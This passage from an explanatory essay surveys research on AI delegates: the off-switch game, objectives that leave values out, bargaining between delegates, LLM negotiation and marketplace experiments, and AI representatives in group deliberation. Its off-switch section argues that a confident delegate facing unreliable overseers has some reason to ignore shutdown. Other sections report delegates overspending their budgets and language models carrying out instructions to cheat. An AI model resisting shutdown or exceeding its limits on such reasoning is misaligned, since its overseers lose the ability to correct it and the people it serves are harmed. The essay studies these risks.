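| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice makes about 0.67 on average by herself and Bob makes 1.9 for her. Bob could charge her a fee of 1.2 each time, and she would still do slightly better with him. The general rule in the paper compares net scores, meaning the expected cost of wrong choices minus the expected gain from right ones:

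$$S^{\mu_{\text{delegate}}}(\text{agent}) \le S^{\mu_{\text{self}}}(\text{principal}).$$

The two $\mu$ terms describe the different sets of problems that the principal and the agent would face, and how likely each problem is. A lower score is better, and the principal should delegate if the condition holds. Delegation can make sense even if the agent is trying to harm her, as long as the worst it can do is better for her than her own best option.

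Reach can just as easily make delegation worse. If we add a sixth box that always costs Alice 20 but earns Bob a commission, and Bob opens it, her average falls from 1.9 to −1.75. Blocking that one box restores most of the benefit and is probably much easier than changing what Bob values. The limits in a mandate likewise make a delegate acceptable by removing the decisions where its different values would do a lot of harm.

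Limits can backfire if they rule out what is best for the user but leave a way round. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that in such cases the user gains by misreporting what she wants. For example, if the managing company caps each repair at £8,000, a resident who knows that the roof needs a £10,000 repair has a reason to report it as two smaller ones. If the company closed this loophole, she would have no reason to lie, but she could not get the repair she needs. The paper applies the same reasoning to people who reword their requests to a language model to get past a safety rule.

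### What happens to values left out of the objective?

A delegate may pursue exactly the goal it received and still do harm, because the goal leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to contracts between people. Nobody can write a contract that covers every possible event, so the parties often leave gaps and expect to renegotiate. The paper recommends that AI researchers likewise assume it will routinely be impossible to state everything a person wants, and design systems to account for what is missing.

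Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how much harm an incomplete objective can cause. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because the agent could raise its score by moving any remaining resources from that feature to the ones in its objective.

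The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent people's limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. The system's objective includes only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The illustration below shows what could happen, using an invented starting point and a minimum of zero.

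| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score rises throughout. The true total also rises at first, so a designer who tested the system early would conclude that it worked.

In this version the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be unlimited under two conditions. First, increasing any feature must eventually become either impossible or not worth the loss in the others. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The first condition is not unusual, since diminishing returns are typically enough to meet it.

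The theorem applies to features that the objective omits completely. Giving a feature even a rough weight is much better than giving it none. If the agent gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, it would end at about 6.3 for each of the first two features and 3.2 for each of the others, for a true total of about 19 out of a possible 20. This matters for delegates built on language models, which usually have some idea of most things people care about. But the benefit of a rough weight depends on diminishing returns. If the features traded off one for one, the agent would reduce an underweighted feature as far as an omitted one.

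Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But it would then have to avoid side effects on many things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person could update the objective regularly to include whatever matters most to her at the time. In the table, she would start with revenue and engagement, then stop the agent midway, when all four features matter equally.

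For this second remedy, they prove that each step improves her situation as long as the agent gives up omitted features only to gain more of the ones in its objective, and doesn't change the world faster than she can respond. The two remedies together lead to the best possible outcome. Regular updates also require that the agent let her make them.

### Would a delegate let someone stop it?

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

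- It can act immediately, which is worth $U$ to her.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always recognises a bad action and stops it, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

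In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she lets it go ahead with an action worth $U$. So the benefit of waiting depends on how good her judgement is. The table uses the 13.6% of dangerous commands that human testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, and the 89% that its classifier stopped.

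| Overseer | Value of waiting | Gain over acting immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every bad action and no good ones | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Stops 89% of bad actions and no good ones | 5.56 | 3.56 |
| Stops 13.6% of bad actions and no good ones | 2.54 | 0.54 |
| Stops 13.6% of bad actions and 10% of good ones | 1.94 | −0.06 |

With an overseer who stops 13.6% of bad actions, waiting stops being worthwhile once she wrongly stops more than about 9% of good ones.

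The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action has a 99% chance of being good, a perfect overseer adds only 0.1. An overseer who catches 13.6% of bad actions adds about 0.014, and that gain disappears if she wrongly stops more than about one good action in 700. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who make mistakes. The robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

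Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

They also give a case in which ignoring the off switch is right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the robot has to judge for itself whether its overseer is as unreliable as a toddler. Under the model, a delegate that knew about the 13.6% catch rate would have some reason to ignore its users' attempts to switch it off, at least when it was confident in its own judgment. If its beliefs were sound, it would be acting in their interests.

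Those beliefs may not be sound, however. The robot in the game shares the person's interests by design and has a realistic idea of how uncertain it should be. A real delegate that is confidently wrong will see little reason to wait when someone most needs to stop it. This is another reason to have ordinary software enforce the off switch and the limits on high-stakes actions, although the person still has to notice when to press the switch.

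### Where the models break down

All these models treat the person's preferences as fixed, although a delegate may be able to change them. If it did so in the off-switch game, her approval would be weaker evidence that an action is good for her. In the repairs example, the delegate could persuade the residents to like expensive work, and the measured bias would fall to zero even though its spending had not improved.

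The residents also knew the full range of possible repairs. Suppose that one repair in a hundred actually needs £50,000. The £8,000 cap leaves it £42,000 short, which adds about 0.18 to the average loss, more than four times the 0.04 they would lose with no cap. A cap chosen for ordinary repairs therefore needs a way to refer unusual ones to a person, even though such referrals are unnecessary in the simple model.

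Herrmann and colleagues assume that the delegator and the agent both hold precise probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected value. They accept that AI systems may not behave this way, but argue that opaque and inconsistent agents would only make alignment harder. This is a good defence of the theorem about handing over every decision, but it doesn't support their more encouraging results in the same way, because a person who delegates on the basis of expected gains may have the probabilities wrong.

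For frequent, low-stakes tasks, the tenant can correct her estimates by experience. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who tried both delegating and deciding alone and kept track of the results. In preliminary tests, the simulated principal settled on the better option across a range of set-ups. They point out that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The tenant can try letting a delegate choose her groceries for a month, but she can't use trial and error to learn whether to let it sell her pension.

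Finally, the delegate in each of these models acts alone, but the tenant's delegate has to negotiate with the landlord's. Even a perfectly aligned delegate may get her a poor lease if the landlord's is a better negotiator.

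## What happens to people's interests when their delegates bargain with each other?

Two delegates can each do what their principals asked and still leave both principals worse off. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tenant would now pay up to £1,200 a month to stay in her flat, and the landlord would accept anything from £900. Any rent in between suits them both, so they have £300 a month to divide. Two equally good negotiators might settle on £1,050. If the landlord's delegate wins 70% of the £300, the rent is £1,110, and the tenant pays £720 a year more than she would at £1,050.

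She would still rather sign that lease than move out. If both sides order their delegates to hold out, the landlord's delegate refuses anything below £1,100, hers refuses anything above £1,000, and both sides do worse because they never reach a deal. The table shows what each side gains per month compared with having no lease.

| | Landlord's delegate is flexible | Landlord's delegate insists on £1,100 |
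|---|---|---|
| Tenant's delegate is flexible | Tenant £150, landlord £150 | Tenant £100, landlord £200 |
| Tenant's delegate insists on £1,000 | Tenant £200, landlord £100 | Nothing for either |

Both orders can be sensible. If the tenant thinks the chance of the landlord holding out is less than one in three, she does best on average by holding out herself, and the landlord can reason the same way. Game theorists call this Chicken. Each side wants the other to give way, but both are hurt if neither does. More obedient delegates would not prevent the clash, because it comes from the orders.

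### Sending a delegate with different aims

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. If the landlord knows that the tenant's delegate cannot go above £1,000, the landlord has to accept £1,000 or find another tenant. Schelling described two ways a principal can use an agent to limit her own options. She can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, or she can use an agent that has its own reasons to be stubborn. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

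Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent whose aims differ from one's own because of how the other side will respond. Suppose the two delegates always split the difference between the most that one would pay and the least that the other would accept. A delegate that values the flat at £1,200 a month, as the tenant does, gets it for £1,050. One that values it at only £1,100 gets it for £1,000, which saves her £600 a year. The tenant gains from the difference in values here, whereas a principal dealing with a single agent usually accepts such a difference as a drawback in return for the agent's knowledge.

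The landlord can copy her by sending a delegate that treats £1,000 as the minimum. The rent then goes back to £1,050, and neither side has gained anything. If both sides exaggerate by another £100, her delegate's maximum is £1,000 and the landlord's delegate's minimum is £1,100, so the delegates cannot reach a deal.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) covers a business version. Two competing firms decide how much to produce, and each owner decides how to pay the manager. An owner can gain by rewarding sales as well as profit, because this leads the manager to produce more and the rival to produce less. The figures below are for an invented market in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. Each owner who rewards sales chooses the most profitable level of reward.

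| What the owners reward | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 400 | 400 |
| Only the first also rewards sales | 450 | 225 |
| Both also reward sales | 288 | 288 |

The owners end up poorer, but their customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52. When firms compete by setting prices instead, each owner prefers a manager who cares less about sales, and prices rise, which benefits the owners at the customers' expense.

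These gains depend on the other side believing that the delegate's aims are fixed. If the landlord suspects that the tenant will raise her delegate's limit after a week, the landlord can wait. Software could make such a commitment more convincing than a human agent's word, since the tenant could let the landlord inspect the code or a signed spending limit. But she would also have to prove that she is really using this delegate and won't replace it.

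### Making a clash less harmful

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for Pareto improvements that principals can adopt without predicting how their delegates will bargain. They assume that the delegates are capable and have no conflicting interests of their own, so any failure comes from the situation the delegates face.

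In one example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Each cell of the payoff table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland's choice ↓ / Bobbesia's choice → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
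| Demand, army | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other country does, raising an army and not demanding the desert leaves a country better off than having no army, whether or not it demands the desert. Both representatives will therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries will go to war and each will lose 5.

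The countries can avoid this by forbidding armies and telling their representatives to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it gave each country a payoff of −5. The representatives now face the same four payoffs as they did with armies, so they should make the same choices. If Aliceland's representative would have won the desert before, it still does. But if both would have demanded it and started a war, they now send unarmed leaders to demand it, and each country actually gets 1.

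The tenant and the landlord could do something similar by agreeing that if both delegates hold out, the lease renews at £1,050. Their delegates would have to bargain as though both holding out still meant no lease. A delegate that took the £1,050 into account would always hold out, since it would lose nothing by doing so. A landlord who had expected £1,100 would then have a reason to reject the arrangement.

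Each side therefore has to verify that the other's delegate uses the altered aims, and the orders must take effect only if both sides adopt them. Otherwise Aliceland could disarm its representative while Bobbesia ordered its own to raise an army and demand the desert. In a longer version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that changing one side's orders is sometimes enough. In their example, two robots share a resource, and one guards it because the other is tempted to take too much. If the second robot's owner credibly rules that out, the first robot can stop guarding, and both get more done.

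### Easier promises to check

Proving what a delegate is aiming for requires examining how it makes decisions. That is hard with a language model, whose written reasoning may leave out what caused its choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose promises that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the players do. The simplest is a promise not to take a certain action. In another, the players promise to turn each combination of moves in a "token game" into a particular real outcome. They then play the token game by writing down their moves, which have no effect by themselves.

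Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In one example, two players can each dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede. If the first player dares and the second concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets nothing. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives that player more. But 8 is the largest total available, and payments let the players share it.

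| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player's token move is to dare and the second's is to swerve, the second player actually concedes and the first pays 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Every payoff in the right-hand column is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no outcome is worse for either of them. A clash is deliberately kept unpleasant, since making it harmless would encourage both to dare.

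The players can also sell an outsider a contract for a fixed sum at the start, agreeing to pay the outsider if their token moves clash. They can afford the payout because they have promised to choose the best real outcome even after a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements existed much more often when token games included payments. But many games have several safe improvements, and players may disagree about which to use. Payments tended to make that disagreement harder to settle because they create more ways to divide the gains.

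*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial answer. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each insists on its own principal's favourite time. The meeting never happens, though both principals would have preferred a third slot to no meeting. The paper proposes that each assistant read the other's code, check whether their usual choices clash, and switch to an agreed alternative if they do. Under fairly mild assumptions about what each side expects of the other, each is willing to switch at least far enough to guarantee each principal a minimum, which is the least that principal could get in any outcome where neither can do better without the other doing worse.

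In the meeting example, an agreement that leaves no gains unused guarantees both principals some benefit. The tenant would have no such guarantee, because a rent of £1,200 also leaves no gains unused but gives all of them to the landlord.

It can also be hard to work out whether one set of orders is a safe improvement on another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that this is computationally hard in general, but that simple step-by-step rules are enough under natural assumptions.

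Altered orders and token games both depend on delegates playing two games the same way when the payoffs have the same pattern. That is a reasonable assumption for a perfectly consistent player, but a language model may bargain differently when only the wording changes. The tests on random games don't show whether this happens, because they used payoff tables, not AI delegates. The meeting assistants' method doesn't need this assumption because it starts from the clash and replaces it with a better outcome. However, it works only if each assistant can read the other's code.

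### When one side has the better negotiator

Even when delegates reach a deal, the better negotiator may take most of the gains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, from electronics to property. They gave both delegates the list price, and also gave the buyer's delegate its budget and the seller's an estimate of the wholesale cost. The delegates had up to 30 rounds to agree.

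Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weaker delegate by comparing the chosen pairs of models on 39 sales that every pair had completed. The table shows three of those pairs.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from list price | Average payment compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

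A weak delegate cost the seller much more than it cost the buyer. One likely reason is that a buyer who bargains badly can still pay the list price, while a seller can be talked down much further. On a monthly rent of £1,050, 2.1% is about £260 a year. The average payment in the table is over a million dollars, so expensive property probably accounts for most of the differences, and the percentages may not apply to small purchases.

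Some delegates also broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to a price above its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. This never happened when the budget was at or above the list price, so only the buyers with the least money were at risk. The limits were only written instructions, and payment software that blocked spending above the budget would have stopped these purchases.

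Generous budgets caused a different problem. Delegates that could afford the list price tended to accept any offer within their budget, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the list price. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points higher at the most favourable budget level than at the least favourable. This looks like strategic delegation, since a tenant might get a lower rent by understating her budget to her delegate. But part of the difference is automatic, because a delegate with a budget below the list price must buy at a discount or not at all.

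These models are all old, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested more recent ones in bargaining games and found that exploitative patterns and biases in judgement persisted.

### Did people with weaker delegates notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI delegates traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their delegates then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them. In the run that counted, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which a delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

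Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When selling the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and when buying, it paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of that. In one run, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while in another, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

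People mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

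With only 28 people, the survey could easily miss a modest preference for Opus. The runs also produced different collections of items, which are harder to compare than two prices for one bicycle. But outside an experiment, the tenant would have even less information, because she would see only one lease. To find out whether her delegate did badly, she would need to know what similar tenants pay.

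Telling a delegate to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. This is consistent with Schelling, because an order to be tough is an advantage only if the other side believes the delegate can't give way.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade small items, and Anthropic was studying its own models. A landlord has more to gain from exploiting a weak delegate than a colleague selling ping-pong balls does. Model quality could therefore have a larger effect in a real housing market, or a smaller one if competition keeps rents close together.

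### Too many offers to compare

Competition helps the tenant only if her delegate compares offers properly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a market Microsoft built for AI delegates. In the larger version, delegates for 100 simulated customers looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 businesses, which also had AI delegates. A purchase was useful to the customer only if it included everything they had asked for.

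When the researchers gave each delegate the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the list, however long it was.

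All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If delegates for tenants behaved like this, landlords would have more reason to answer fast than to lower the rent. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. The customers were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed their losses. Newer models may search better.

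### Are people less honest when a delegate acts for them?

People may also ask a delegate to do things they wouldn't do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report, about three quarters were honest. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

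Choosing "profit" lets someone benefit from a lie without saying what the lie should be. In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or a language model. They didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to, but the models were much more likely to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

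Earlier experiments had suggested that delegates make people behave better. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) asked people to divide money with someone else, either directly or by programming an agent. Those who programmed an agent made fairer offers and were less willing to accept unfair ones. People also became fairer without an agent when they had to decide in advance how they would respond. De Melo and colleagues think that planning ahead makes people consider the other side and rely on social norms.

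Both results can be true because the tasks and the instructions differed. Someone programming an offer has to choose the other person's share, and an even split is an obvious standard. Someone who picks "profit" for a die-rolling task doesn't have to specify a lie or think about anyone it might harm. But the type of instruction can't be the whole explanation, because people were also less honest about die rolls when they gave a delegate explicit rules than when they reported for themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of AI delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. An experiment that gave the same people chances to share and to lie, and varied only how they instructed the delegate, would help answer it.

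For the lease, this suggests that the delegate should ask the tenant about specific conduct, such as whether it may falsely claim that she has been offered another flat. She then has to approve or forbid the lie, a decision she never has to make if she only writes "get the rent as low as you can".

Planning ahead can also make a deal less likely. In another of de Melo and colleagues' experiments, people who negotiated through agents were less likely to reach agreement with an unfair counterpart. If a tenant decides in advance that £1,050 is the only fair rent, her delegate might reject £1,110, which she would have accepted in person to keep her home. The delegate should show her the final offer before it ends the negotiation.

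## Can AI delegates stand in for people in votes and deliberations?

When two delegates bargain over a lease, the tenant can at least compare the result with the rent she hoped to pay. In the residents' vote on insulation, her delegate is one of forty voters and the outcome may be the same whatever it does, so it is less clear what representing her well would mean.

Some writers want AI delegates to do this for whole countries. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen a delegate that votes on each piece of legislation according to its owner's views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes ballots with hundreds of questions, on which a proxy acts when its owner's position is clear and otherwise asks her.

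AI delegates appeal partly because elections make people choose between whole party programmes, although many would rather mix them. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) fine-tuned language models on some of the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between individual policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models tended to predict the remaining choices better than a simple rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

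### What does a delegate have to match?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define good representation in terms of a decision mechanism, meaning the rules that turn what people say and do into an outcome. In the tenant's building, the mechanism might be a show of hands, or a chair who drafts a plan, collects comments and redrafts it. A delegate could match the tenant in three ways, from strictest to most lenient:

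- Same words: in every situation, the delegate is as likely as she is to say any given thing.
- Same step: at every stage, its contribution has the same expected effect as hers.
- Same result: the whole process ends with the same expected payoffs.

A delegate that says what the person it represents would have said also has the same effect on each step, and so produces the same result. But a delegate can produce the same result without matching the person's effect on each step, and it can match that effect without matching their words.

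Requiring the delegate to copy her words is too strict a test because much of what people say makes no difference. If she would have written "I can't afford this" and the delegate writes "the monthly charge is too high for my household", a chair who counts objections will treat the two alike. Requiring the delegate to match her at every step is also too strict, because the match has to hold for every way of valuing a remark, including one that rewards a friendly tone.

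Similar wording is also too weak a test. An exact copy of a person would pass all three tests, but nobody can build one, and small differences can grow over several rounds. Suppose the tenant mainly distrusts the builder, and her delegate's first comment is almost identical to hers but doesn't mention the builder. The chair then lowers the charge in the plan but keeps the same builder, the residents turn to discussing the charge, and they vote on a plan that she might have steered them away from.

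Jarrett and colleagues therefore prefer the test of results. A delegate meets this condition of representational equivalence if its participation yields the same expected results as the principal's own would have. They measure how far a delegate falls short by

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\big[Q(\omega)\big],\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\big[Q(\omega)\big]\Big).$$

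Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour of the real group and $\tilde\pi$ is its behaviour with the delegate in it. Under mechanism $\tau$, each behaviour leads to an outcome $\omega$, which is worth $Q(\omega)$ to the participants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the average worth in the two cases. The maximum is the largest gap across the mechanisms and payoffs considered, so a low score means the delegate does well even in the worst of these cases.

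The score depends heavily on which cases the test includes. Suppose the tenant would vote no, but her delegate votes yes.

| Rule | Other 39 households | If she votes no | If the delegate votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24 yes, 15 no | Passes, 24–16 | Passes, 25–15 |
| Majority | 20 yes, 19 no | Fails, 20–20 | Passes, 21–19 |
| Unanimity | 39 yes | Fails | Passes |

A test that used only the top row would give a perfect score to a delegate that does the opposite of what the tenant wants, so it also needs to include close votes and other rules. But Jarrett and colleagues prove that if a test covers every conceivable mechanism and payoff, matching every step becomes the same as copying her words, although the test of results can still be more lenient. A definition based on outcomes also ignores that the tenant may object to a delegate that voted against her wishes, even if the scheme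 would have passed anyway.

### A mediator that predicts votes

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea in the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In small groups, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The machine counted the predicted rankings like votes to choose which statements to show the group. Members then ranked those statements, criticised the winner and voted on revised versions.

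The machine predicts votes, but people take part themselves and can reject what it offers. Group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats professionals. Members also preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three. Their views moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly.

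Jarrett and colleagues used this mediator to test how well language models could represent people. They drew on records of 1,662 group discussions with 2,290 participants, and trained models to write the critique that a particular person would have written of a draft statement. Each model saw the draft, that person's opinion on the question, and what the person had written about other questions. The researchers then gave the mediator the models' critiques instead of the real ones.

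The revised statements suited the group noticeably less well with ordinary models, but about as well as the originals with fine-tuned ones, even when models replaced every member's critique. People's writing on other questions predicted their critiques much better than age, income, politics and other demographic facts did.

In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The smaller fine-tuned model just agreed with the draft, while the larger one raised the participant's concern.

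This is evidence that a delegate can supply one contribution to a discussion after the person has stated an opinion. The mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one person made little difference even when the delegate was poor. The study used a model to estimate how well each statement suited people, rather than asking them. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such representatives to try out decision procedures, not to replace human accountability.

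### Habermolt: deliberating while the user is away

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, went further and built a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. When they wrote their report, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. It works as follows:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views.
2. On a schedule she sets, it looks through open deliberations, joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her, and writes a short opinion for her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her about the topic first.
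3. Any agent can propose a consensus statement, and every agent ranks all the statements.
4. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method. A statement that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons wins. If the comparisons go round in a circle, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between statements.
5. The user can later edit the memory, opinion, ranking or any statement her agent wrote, and the site recalculates the winner.

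Participants don't have to be present at the same time. If a statement arrives late, the site puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider.

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the opinions were faithful, so they used cosine similarity to measure how alike the opinions within a deliberation were. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when the texts are more alike.

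| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users' involvement began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles of their users wrote slightly more similar opinions (a rank correlation of 0.15), although people with long profiles may be a narrower group.

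A plausible explanation is that an agent without specific information about its user's views falls back on its model's usual view of the topic. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who complete one may already hold more distinctive views. Similar texts can also be accurate if the users agree with each other. To check, the researchers would have to interview people after their agents had written for them and compare their answers with the texts.

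### Agreement on something vague

Low and colleagues tested whether Habermolt could produce consensus statements that both felt like everyone's own and gave an official something to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement suited each agent's profile better than one that a single model had written from all the opinions. The models also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

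| Method | How often it beat the comparison statement (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two qualities trade off, because a statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters. The OpenAI judge's scores fit that conclusion well. The Anthropic judge, however, rated the specific statement as suiting the agents nearly as well as Habermolt's own and as far more actionable. Because the two judges disagree so much and no users rated the statements, the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

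The process seems to favour vague statements, since an average score of around 2 means a statement gives a direction but no details. In the insulation example, such a statement might be "the building should become more energy-efficient in a fair way", which all forty households could support without learning whether their charges would rise.

### Hardly anyone corrected their agent

Users were supposed to catch misrepresentation by checking what their agents had said. A weekly email pointed each user to something her agent had done that might misrepresent her. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one.

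The other 83 may not have been satisfied. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, think people don't bother to check when a deliberation won't change anything. A vote that raised the tenant's monthly charge would give her more reason to check, but reviewers of other AI systems have shown that people with a reason to check don't always do it well.

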